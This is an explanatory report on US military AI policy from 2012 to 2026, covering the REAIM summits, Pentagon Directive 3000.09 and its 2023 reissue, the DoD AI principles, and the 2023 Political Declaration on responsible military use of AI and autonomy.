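# Why the United States did not endorse the 2026 REAIM declaration: its military AI policy from 2012 to 2026

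## The A Coruña decision and the forums where military AI is discussed

On 4 and 5 February 2026, governments, companies and researchers met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summit's non-binding document, Pathways to Action, addressed how to put the principles of the two earlier summits into practice. The United States and China attended the summit but did not endorse the document, according to the Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The US decision stood out because the country had endorsed the documents of both earlier summits and had launched its own declaration on the same subject in 2023.

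A state that endorses such a text declares political support for it. News reports often use the word "sign", which makes the text sound like a treaty. The United States neither gained nor lost any legal obligation in A Coruña, so the significance of its refusal depends on what these texts cover and what kind of promise they contain.

### What "military AI" covers

The term "military AI capabilities" covers much more than weapons. According to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), a commentary on the American declaration, it also includes software that helps commanders to decide, and systems for payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion. The commentary is by Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser who helped to develop the declaration, and Chris Jenks, a law-of-war adviser to the US Army.

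An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. A drone that circles over a front, recognises a radar vehicle from its sensor data and dives on it without anyone confirming the choice would fit the definition. If an operator watches and can stop the attack, the Pentagon calls the system human-supervised. If a person chose the target beforehand and the weapon only has to reach it, as with many guided missiles, the system is semi-autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that these categories depend on the operator's role rather than the machine's sophistication. Senior American defence officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed fully autonomous lethal weapons.

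No international definition of autonomous weapons exists, and states disagree over one partly because it would affect which weapons a future rule covers. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) described the 2025 debate in Geneva in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to require that a weapon identify targets as well as select and engage them, since a looser wording might cover ordinary guided missiles. Most other states thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it. The United States, China, Israel and Russia wanted to keep the word "lethal". Most states wanted to remove it, because the definition might otherwise not cover weapons that wound people or destroy buildings.

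A decision support system leaves the choice to a person. For example, software might combine drone video, intercepted signals and satellite images to propose a list of buildings to strike, which an officer then approves or rejects. Steene and Jenks give an administrative example, a program that screens soldiers for promotion. The worry is unintended bias. Steene and Jenks add that some bias in such a program may be deliberate, for instance if the army wants to promote more air defence specialists or more people with language skills.

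The drone and the target list raise different problems. With the drone, all the human judgment comes early, when a commander decides where to send it, for how long and against what kind of object. The drone then encounters circumstances the commander never saw, such as an ambulance parked beside the radar. So the hard questions are how predictably the weapon behaves, how tightly people can limit its area and time of operation, and who answers for a strike that no one specifically chose.

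A person still makes every choice from the target list, but the choice can become a formality. Steene and Jenks describe "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much and agree with its recommendations without thinking. Speed makes this worse. According to Bruun and colleagues, governments that sent the UN their views on military AI named the shrinking time for targeting decisions among their main concerns. A rule that a human must approve each strike would change almost nothing for the target list, because a human already approves those strikes, though it would change a great deal for the drone.

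### What each kind of text commits a state to

Under international law, a treaty binds the states that join it. American usage is narrower. As Mulligan (2023) explained to Congress in *International Law and Agreements*, the word there means an agreement that the executive branch negotiates and signs, two-thirds of the Senate approves and the president ratifies. The president can also bind the country through an executive agreement, without that Senate vote. A state that breaks either kind of agreement is legally responsible, and the other parties can demand reparation and, where a court has jurisdiction, sue.

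A UN General Assembly resolution is a recommendation to the states that vote on it, so a government that votes yes and then does the opposite has not broken the law by that alone. Resolutions have more force inside the UN, where the Assembly can instruct the Secretary-General to write a report or set up a meeting. Lawyers also cite resolutions as evidence of what states believe the law to be, and customary international law develops from that belief together with consistent practice.

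A political declaration creates no legal obligation. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, is now trying to describe such texts more exactly. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, reported a draft definition of them as written agreements between states or international organisations which "as such" create no rights or obligations under international law. Schachter (1977), in the classic account of what follows a breach, *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, concluded that the injured side has no claim to reparation and no remedy in court, because he found no sign that states treated a broken political promise as grounds for either. He also warned that a promise's lack of legal force does not mean a government may act as if it had never made it.

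Such texts appeal to presidents because they are easy to make. The United States told the Commission that it uses them routinely, that they don't need approval from Congress, and that it avoids the words "shall" and "agree" so that nobody mistakes them for treaties. Some must be sent to Congress and published afterwards. But a later president can presumably also drop them without a vote in Congress.

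An internal directive binds a government's own staff but makes no commitment to foreign governments. The main American example is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapon systems. Officials and officers have to follow it because their superiors issued it, and the chain of command deals with breaches. The Pentagon can rewrite it, though Congress requires notice of any change within 30 days. For an engineer or a programme manager, such a rule probably matters more day to day than any declaration the State Department has endorsed.

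As Steene and Jenks point out, the fundamental principles of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, already bind every state as customary law. A state that declines to endorse a declaration is still bound by them.

### Why governments argue over texts that bind no one

One reason a state might refuse to endorse a declaration it could easily break is that states often keep such promises. Schachter's example is an understanding of 1908 in which Japan agreed to restrict the emigration of labourers to the United States, and the United States agreed not to pass laws that discriminated against Japanese immigrants. It was probably never legally binding, yet it shaped what both governments did for nearly two decades. It did not stop Congress from passing the immigration law of 1924, which discriminated against Japanese immigrants and ended the arrangement.

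Non-binding texts also lead to further texts. Steene and Jenks quote the United States describing its own declaration as the "beginning of a process" that would produce strong international norms. According to Fife, some members of the International Law Commission noted that an agreement need not be binding to count when lawyers interpret a treaty. A government that dislikes where a process may end has reason to object early, when objecting is easier.

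Governments also fear falling behind. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters in A Coruña that they face a "prisoner's dilemma", a game in which two players would both do better if both held back, but each is worst off if it holds back alone, so neither does. Governments want responsible limits but do not want to be the only ones keeping them. The comparison is limited, since a declaration does not take weapons away from anyone.

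A military faces the dilemma only to the extent that it would follow the text, or expects its own lawyers, parliament and allies to hold it to what it endorsed.

### Four places where states discuss it

REAIM is a series of summits started by the Netherlands and South Korea, held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* describes the United States as a "key founder", which fits its active part in the first two meetings better than it fits who convened them. Companies, academics and campaign groups take part alongside governments, and the outcome document, REAIM (2026), describes the process as "State-led, multistakeholder". In the A Coruña programme, the first day was for open discussion and side events, and the second was for ministers to settle the text and the hosts to announce who had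 endorsed it.

Governments do not vote on the REAIM declaration. Each decides for itself whether to endorse it, at the summit or later, and the declaration stands even if some refuse. For that reason, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary by Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu published by RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, treats endorsement as a "barometer" of how far states support limits on military AI. REAIM also has no permanent organization, and the A Coruña summit ended without any indication of whether there would be a fourth.

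The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit, but the declaration is separate from the REAIM documents and has its own membership. Washington drafted the text and other states joined by endorsing it. The endorsing states undertook to keep talking to one another and to refine the measures or add new ones. The copy in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) contains no voting rule. In March 2024 the State Department hosted the first plenary meeting, where the endorsing states planned three working groups under Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Such a group depends heavily on its convener, and Just Security reports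 that the process stopped after the change of administration in 2025.

Every member state has a seat at the UN in New York. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, debates draft resolutions each autumn and sends those it approves to the full Assembly for a final vote. Any state can propose a draft. Austria has led on autonomous weapons since 2023, and the Netherlands and South Korea brought the wider subject of military AI to the Committee in 2024, straight after the Seoul summit. Because the Assembly decides by vote, no single country can block a text. Smaller states also have a practical reason to like New York. Bruun and colleagues note that all of them keep diplomats there, while some have none in Geneva.

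The oldest of these discussions takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its member states began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and have met as a group of governmental experts since 2017. The group covers only lethal autonomous weapons, so its work does not extend to the case of the officer with the software's target list. Its chair, most recently the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, keeps a "rolling text" that delegations go through section by section. The group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate elements of a possible instrument, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding.

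The group works by consensus, so a single objector can block a text that everyone else accepts. A refusal like the US one in A Coruña would have been a veto in Geneva. The group has agreed on broad principles, such as that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible, but by the end of 2025 it had not decided to negotiate a treaty. Most states still preferred the Geneva group.

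States that lose patience with the consensus process in Geneva could negotiate a treaty in the General Assembly, or outside the UN altogether, as governments did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No single state could then veto the text, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the countries most likely to block a text in Geneva are also the most likely to stay out.

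## The Pentagon's own rules, 2012 to January 2023

The Pentagon had a policy on autonomous weapons before states began to discuss them in Geneva. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. ICRAC, a campaign group of academics, called it the first openly declared national policy of its kind in *US killer robot policy*, and complained that readers widely mistook it for a policy of caution. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or promise that a human will always decide when a robot kills, although some thought it made that promise. A few months before the directive, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had urged the military to "more aggressively use autonomy", as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time.

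Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary of defense under President Biden, reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023), Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the directive, attributed the timing to the rule that the Pentagon must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. A 2026 order called for a further update.

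### What the directive covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to the design, purchase, testing and use of weapons with autonomous functions, lethal or not. It does not apply to mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes cyber capabilities because other policies already govern them, Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023). It does not cover systems that are not weapons, which presumably leaves out software that only drafts a target list for an officer. The directive binds only the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones, or to the police and border agencies.

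The 2023 text keeps the Pentagon's three categories but calls human-supervised weapons "operator-supervised". It counts them as autonomous because they select their own targets, even though an operator can stop them.

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on what counts as selecting a target. An operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, and the 2023 text defines that term for the first time. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. An officer who fires at the column on a certain road has selected the target. If the officer instead launches a weapon against any tank of that model in the valley, the weapon selects the target. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, considered this the most significant clarification in the new text because the term had caused considerable confusion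 (Scharre 2023, in *Noteworthy*). He later moved to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

All weapons under the directive need realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, a legal review, and controls that trained operators can understand. They must also complete an attack within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. If they can't, they must break off the attack or get further input from an operator.

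### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Some autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding (making the weapon available for real operations). Laboratory work and field experiments come before formal development and need no such approval. In practice this exempts a lot of work. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that even the most advanced American programmes, such as the Air Force's uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft, were still experimental.

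Before development, the three officials are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. All three have to approve. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
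- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels and fire only at equipment;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example some forms of electronic attack.

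Any autonomous weapon meant to target people therefore needs senior review, but the directive does not prohibit such weapons. Weapons exempt from this review must still meet the general requirements, and officials must record the reason for the exemption before development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this requirement to a box on a form. Before 2023, a weapon could pass through the procurement system without anyone having to consider whether it needed senior review.

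In cases of "urgent military need", any official who takes part in these reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. A waiver removes the approvals and their checklists, but not the testing rules or the armed services' legal review, which other parts of the directive require. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

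### One loitering munition, with and without review

Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition, a small drone that carries a warhead and can circle for forty minutes. A commander marks out a square ten kilometres across. The munition searches it for mobile air defence radars and dives on any it detects, without anyone confirming the attack. An Army laboratory can build and fly prototypes of this weapon without asking the three officials for approval.

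When the Army wants to begin formal development, it checks the exemptions in the directive's flow chart. The munition counts as autonomous because the commander has chosen a type of target and not a particular radar. It doesn't qualify for an exemption because no one has approved a similar weapon before, its warhead is lethal, and it isn't defending a base, a ship or another drone. The Army therefore has to send a request to the under secretary for policy. A working group from the policy, procurement, research, testing, legal and AI offices and the Joint Staff then helps the three officials but has no vote. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the group's job is to "put the paper package together".

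The officials must verify seven things. The design must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, which they would do here mainly by setting the square, the time limit and the type of target. The munition must stop or contact an operator if it cannot keep to those limits. Its design and planned use must account for risks to anything that isn't a target, such as an ambulance beside the radar. The munition must also resist tampering and hacking, and keep the likelihood and consequences of failure low. There must be a plan for realistic tests, a plan to follow the Pentagon's AI principles if the munition uses AI, and a preliminary legal review. If the officials doubt that the munition can tell a military radar from one at a civilian airport, they can refuse, and the flow chart then leads to "Do not develop or field the system."

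If they approve, the Army develops the munition and returns for the second review, where it must present results instead of plans. Tests must have covered what an enemy might do, such as setting up decoys, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the munition quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need adequate training, the legal review must be complete, and the Army needs a way to detect when field conditions have changed enough to cause failures.

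Approval covers only the use the officials considered. If the Army later adapts the munition to attack supply trucks, or moves it from open desert to a city, the change will probably be large enough to require both reviews again.

If an operator instead picks out a particular radar on a video feed, and the munition can attack only that radar, the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt, even though its airframe, sensor and warhead are the same as before. The exemption holds only if the autonomous mode has been removed. If the engineers keep it as a backup for when jamming cuts the link to the operator, the Army still needs the senior review. The original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), explicitly barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from selecting its own targets when communications fail. The 2023 text does not repeat that sentence,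 though its condition that the weapon have no autonomous mode seems to cover most of the same cases.

### What the 2023 reissue changed

The reissue made some rules stricter and others looser.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Those defending crewed bases, or on board crewed platforms | Also networked weapons located elsewhere, and weapons defending uncrewed vehicles |
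| Changes to an approved weapon | New tests | New tests as needed, and new senior reviews if the change is substantial |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that the weapon works as intended | To "provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Who requests a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four officials |
| Legal review under a waiver | Expressly protected | Not mentioned in the waiver clause |

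Scharre concludes from the new limit on area that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The wider exemptions, however, loosen the rules. When a defensive weapon stood beside the people it protected, they could walk over and shut it down if it malfunctioned. A networked weapon may be far from its operator and can still fire if the network fails. Breaking Defense pointed out that this could save lives if an enemy jammed the network before a missile attack, but could also kill people if the system fired by mistake, as Patriot air defence launchers did in 2003.

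Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University told Breaking Defense that the exemption for weapons defending uncrewed vehicles depends heavily on what "defending" means. A robot dog carrying supplies could get an autonomous cannon to protect itself without senior approval, and then fire on enemy tanks it happened to meet. The exemption lets the weapon target only equipment, but tanks usually have people in them. The wording supports this reading, since Scharre noticed that the exemption for crewed bases and ships is limited to sudden or massed attacks, while the one for uncrewed vehicles has no such condition.

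Another complaint, from Human Rights Watch, is less convincing. The organisation worried that a new definition of "unintended engagement" covered only force aimed at the wrong target, and no longer covered civilian harm from damage to something nearby. But it quoted only the first half of the definition, and the second half still includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage". A Pentagon official replied that the aim had been to broaden the definition.

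It is hard to tell whether any of these rules has ever stopped or delayed a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Perhaps no programme had got far enough, or those that had were exempt or had waivers. The Pentagon's announcement of the reissue, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, called the department a "transparent global leader". Five days later, when campaigners asked whether any weapon had been through the review since 2019, an official said he could not comment on individual systems. Congress has since demanded an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

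The lack of reviews may be partly because nobody knew how to start one. Scharre says the old directive did not make clear whom to approach. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons, thought the new directive's clearer procedure would give programme managers a "green light", since they would know in advance which requirements they had to meet. The clearer procedure may well lead to both more reviews and more autonomous weapons.

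### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The central standard, that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", did not change in 2023. It covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander who understands the loitering munition and sends it into a suitable area could meet the standard without seeing the radar it destroys.

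The fullest official explanation is the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the expert group in Geneva. In the paper, "appropriate" is flexible because the right level varies between weapons, settings and even functions within one weapon. A ship's defensive gun can hit an incoming missile faster and more accurately than a human gunner, so less human involvement may be better there. The paper also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike the machine recommends controls the weapon but exercises little judgment. Automation can even improve judgment by taking over basic tasks and giving the operator time to understand the wider situation.

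The machine itself also does not have to determine whether a target is lawful. A commander can confine it to an area that is wholly a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, much as artillery crews fire at an area. Engineers can instead build it to detect signals that civilian objects rarely give off, as many states already do with weapons that home in on enemy radar.

The standard sets no minimum level of human judgment, and it does not limit how long a weapon may search, how large an area it may cover or how many targets it may attack. Human Rights Watch objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level is or who determines it. For weapons that go through the review procedure, the reviewing officials decide, but they don't have to publish their reasons.

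The American reply is persuasive against a single fixed level of human involvement, since a missile interceptor and a munition that searches for vehicles call for different levels, but it doesn't rule out publishing a minimum for each. The button example shows that control is insufficient, not that it is unnecessary. Human Rights Watch uses "control" to mean both the mental judgment and the physical act, so it would presumably object to the button-presser too. The deeper disagreement is over whether some weapons should be prohibited regardless of what senior officials consider appropriate. Human Rights Watch wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and any that operate without meaningful human control, while the directive allows the Pentagon to approve both.

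### The AI principles of 2020 and the pathway of 2022

The directive is about autonomy, which does not always involve AI. A munition that follows a fixed rule for recognising one radar signal could be autonomous without any machine learning. The Pentagon adopted separate principles for AI in February 2020, during Trump's first administration, after 15 months of consultation by an advisory board under Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* lists five:

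- **Responsible:** staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- **Equitable:** the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology, and can audit its methods and data.
- **Reliable:** each system has well-defined uses, and the Pentagon tests its safety and effectiveness within them throughout its life.
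- **Governable:** people can detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves.

The principles apply to combat and non-combat uses, so they cover the target list and the promotion software that the directive leaves out. They are also very general. In *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020), The Next Web complained that they contained little detail about the battlefield and that "appropriate levels of judgment" was open to many interpretations.

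The Pentagon tried to supply some of that detail in June 2022 with its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which sets out evaluation criteria, research priorities and plans for reusable code. The 2023 directive required AI in weapons to comply with both documents. It also required the Pentagon's AI and research offices to write "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing them.

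Mark Esper, Trump's defense secretary in 2020, presented the principles as part of a plan to "accelerate the adoption of AI", and the Pentagon's announcement linked them to Trump's AI initiative. At that time, the Trump administration saw no conflict between publishing ethical rules for military AI and adopting the technology faster.

### The American position in Geneva

American diplomats presented the directive as a model of how a state could manage these weapons through its own procedures. They described its requirements to other delegations in U.S. Mission Geneva's *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (2015). In the 2018 paper, the United States argued against new international standards. It said that the law of war already applies to every weapon, that commanders remain responsible for the force they use however sophisticated the machine is, and that technology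 changes so quickly that new standards might soon be obsolete. It recommended instead that states share experience and review their own weapons carefully.

The United States also argued that autonomy could protect civilians. U.S. Mission Geneva's *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) lists several ways it could do so, including munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, better awareness of where civilians are, and faster and more precise targeting. A treaty banning the technology outright would rule out those benefits.

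The worry about obsolescence is weaker than it looks, because the directive's main rules hardly changed in ten years during which deep learning transformed AI. Horowitz called the reissue "not a major policy change". Rules this general evidently can last, so obsolescence is a stronger objection to detailed technical standards than to, for example, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Pointing to existing law doesn't settle the matter either, because supporters of a treaty want limits that existing law does not spell out.

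President Biden's administration also opposed a treaty, but was more willing to put shared standards in writing. In December 2021 the United States proposed that states spend two years considering a voluntary code of conduct. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that the idea won little support, and argued that voluntary measures would pave the way for widespread use of the weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reported that Austria, New Zealand and many others wanted a total ban, while Russia joined the United States in rejecting a binding agreement.

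In October 2022 the United States joined about 70 states at the UN in a *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), a compromise that supporters of a treaty and supporters of a voluntary code could both accept. It called for "appropriate rules and measures, such as principles, good practices, limitations and constraints". It also called for "appropriate control, judgement and involvement" by humans, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. Three months later the Pentagon deleted several references to "control" from its directive, and an official said the word had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". In 2025 American delegates still disputed that human control is a legal requirement, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

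Opposition to a treaty therefore cannot by itself explain why the United States refused to endorse the A Coruña declaration, which was voluntary. The 2018 paper is a closer precedent because it advised states against codifying even good practice. But Trump's first administration was not consistent on this. In 2019 the United States and the other members of the Geneva convention endorsed eleven non-binding principles on autonomous weapons. The Biden administration put more effort into voluntary standards. In February 2023, a few weeks after reissuing the directive, it launched the Political Declaration, which drew on the Pentagon's rules.

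## The Political Declaration, 2023 and 2024

The United States launched the Political Declaration on 16 February 2023, the last day of the first REAIM summit in The Hague. It also endorsed the summit's document, the Call to Action, that day. The Political Declaration surprised some people at the meeting, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* (2023).

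### The Call to Action

Some 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended the summit, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023).

The Call to Action, REAIM (2023), has 25 points. Most of the first sixteen are statements about military AI, for example that it can reduce harm to civilians and that nobody can foresee all its consequences. Another is that a military may fall behind if it adopts AI too slowly and may cause accidental harm if it adopts AI before enough testing. The other nine points are mostly invitations for states to write national strategies, researchers to study the problems and companies to share good practice. The document does not contain the word "weapon", and its firmest sentence is a promise to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when militaries use AI.

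A government could endorse all of this without changing anything in its armed forces, which probably helps explain why both the United States and China did. Human rights experts complained that the text was not binding and ignored concerns such as AI-guided drones, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. China recommended working through the UN.

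Counts of the endorsers differ slightly. Courthouse News reported on the day that 60 countries had endorsed the text and about twenty others had attended without endorsing it. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law, gives 57 endorsers. The endorsers included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the hosts had not invited. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse the text.

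### Why Washington wanted a separate text

One reason was that the United States hoped to define irresponsible behaviour "in far more granular detail" than the REAIM Call to Action did, according to *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, a student research report (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026). Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, wrote in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use of AI* (2024) that the Call to Action mainly urged states to acknowledge the importance of military AI and of safety standards, without substantial new measures.

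According to Defense One's *US Woos Other Nations for Military-AI Ethics Pact* (2023), the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons covered only a small part of military AI, and the US government saw a chance to agree on norms for the rest, including data collection, testing and monitoring.

Rivalry with China and Russia was another reason for the declaration. A senior defence official told reporters that neither country had publicly explained how it ensured its military AI worked safely, and that the declaration would contrast with their "more opaque policies". China had endorsed the Call to Action, so that document could hardly draw the same contrast.

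American officials wanted supporters well beyond NATO, in Asia and Latin America. Their existing forum for sharing practices, the Pentagon's AI Partnership for Defense, included only 16 countries. Kahn thought the United States had missed an opportunity by publishing its own rules for years without urging other states to adopt similar ones. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* reported that Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state who announced the declaration, welcomed "any country" interested in joining.

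The separate process also let Washington discuss military uses of AI with other governments behind closed doors. A year later, Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, contrasted these talks with the UN, which brings together all countries on all issues, and with REAIM, which includes activists (Breaking Defense, *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*, 2024).

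The United States could act on these reasons without being hostile to REAIM, and in 2023 it saw its own declaration as an addition to the summit's text. Jenkins argued in her speech at the summit for "responsible speed", meaning that militaries should pursue the benefits of AI while behaving safely and lawfully.

### The ten measures of November 2023

The first version had twelve practices. American diplomats then negotiated the wording with other governments, which endorsed a version with ten measures, lettered A to J, in November 2023. The US State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* gives the full text. Steene and Jenks published their commentary also in November 2023.

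- A. Armed forces should adopt these principles and put them into practice. Steene and Jenks take this to mean that endorsement creates work for defence ministries as well as for diplomats.
- B. States should take appropriate steps to ensure that their forces use AI lawfully. A legal review is one such step, and training or a procedure for reporting violations could be another. States should also consider how AI could protect civilians better, beyond what the law demands.
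- C. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications, whether or not it is a weapon. The commentary's example is the senior review under Directive 3000.09.
- D. Militaries should take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias, for example by race, religion or sex.
- E. The relevant staff should take appropriate care when they develop, deploy or use AI. For developers, this includes looking for risks from the start of a project.
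- F. The relevant defence staff should be able to understand and audit how engineers developed a system, including its data sources.
- G. People who use a system, or approve its use, need enough training to know what it can and can't do, and to avoid trusting it too much.
- H. Each system should have an explicit, well-defined use, and engineers should design it for that use. Steene and Jenks warn that the vaguer the use, the greater the chance of outcomes nobody intended.
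- I. Militaries should test each system for safety, security and effectiveness throughout its life. If a system keeps learning after deployment, they should check that its critical safety features still work.
- J. Militaries should have appropriate safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. One example in the commentary is AI on a space rocket that monitors the flight and can destroy the rocket faster than other methods allow.

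The measure on bias adapts the Pentagon's 2020 principle on equity. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the declaration also applies to decision support systems.

Under the declaration, an army that gives an officer target lists from such a system would first have to decide what the software is for, such as finding artillery in open country, and test it on that task. It would keep records of the data so that its auditors could work out why the software had listed a school as a target. It would teach the officer in which conditions the software tends to fail. Someone would need the means to switch the software off if it began to list the wrong buildings. The army alone would decide how many errors are too many and how long the officer should spend on each target, since the declaration sets no figure for either.

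Some of the measures overlap with binding law. In Duke University's *The law and the U.S.' new declaration on military uses of AI* (2023), Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, wrote of the February version that states already have a legal duty to review new weapons, and that a commander who brings a destructive AI system into battle must already understand how it is likely to behave. He worried that governments would treat these duties as optional because they appeared in a list of voluntary practices. The November text is a little clearer, since its introduction adds that military use of AI "must" comply with applicable international law, but it still does not separate the legal duties from the voluntary practices.

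### "Appropriate", "relevant" and "unintended"

Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". It qualifies the legal steps, the senior oversight, the care that staff take, the judgments of users, the testing and the safeguards. Steene and Jenks explain it as a sliding scale for testing and safeguards, under which a military should do more to prevent failures that would have worse consequences. A missile, for example, needs different tests from a payroll program. But each state decides for itself where a system belongs on the scale.

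In the measure on care, "relevant" limits the people involved to the staff who work on a particular system, since most of a defence ministry has nothing to do with it. The word has a bigger effect in the measure on audits, where only a state's own defence staff need to understand and audit its systems. Steene and Jenks confirm that this measure gives outsiders no such role, so a foreign government, a journalist or an ally could not cite it to demand the records of a strike that went wrong.

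"Unintended" leaves room for bias that a military wants, such as a promotion program that favours people with language skills. The measure on safeguards also uses the word, so it doesn't cover harm that a commander expected and accepted, although the law of war and the measure on lawful use still apply to such harm. "Minimise" is also a qualifier, which Steene and Jenks defend by arguing that no one can eliminate unintended bias completely.

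Each of these limits is reasonable on its own, but together they make it very hard to show that a state has broken its promise, because a government can nearly always reply that it considered its testing or oversight appropriate.

### What changed between February and November

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced the February version's twelve practices, so readers can compare the two versions line by line.

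| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control of all actions critical to decisions on their use | No mention |
| Human judgment | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
| Lawful use | "Effective" steps to ensure that forces "only" use AI lawfully | "Appropriate" steps, without "only" |
| Senior oversight | Of "all" high-consequence AI | "All" omitted, but oversight should be effective and appropriate |
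| Principles | States adopt and publish principles | Armed forces adopt the declaration's principles |
| Audits | Auditable development | Development that relevant defence staff can understand and audit |
| Switching off | Engineers build in the ability | One example of an appropriate safeguard |
| Exports | States discuss how the practices apply | No mention |
| Automation bias | No mention | Training should reduce it |
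| Protection of civilians | No specific mention | States consider how AI could improve it |

In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, Depp (2024), a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, judged nearly all the changes to be improvements or very minor, except for the loss of the nuclear statement. He welcomed the attention to automation bias and the call for systems to be transparent as well as auditable. He also thought the change from "deliberate" to "proactive" steps against bias was meaningful, because it suggested that militaries should fix bias before it causes trouble. A simpler explanation for the new wording is that NATO's principles already used "proactive", and more than half of the endorsers were European.

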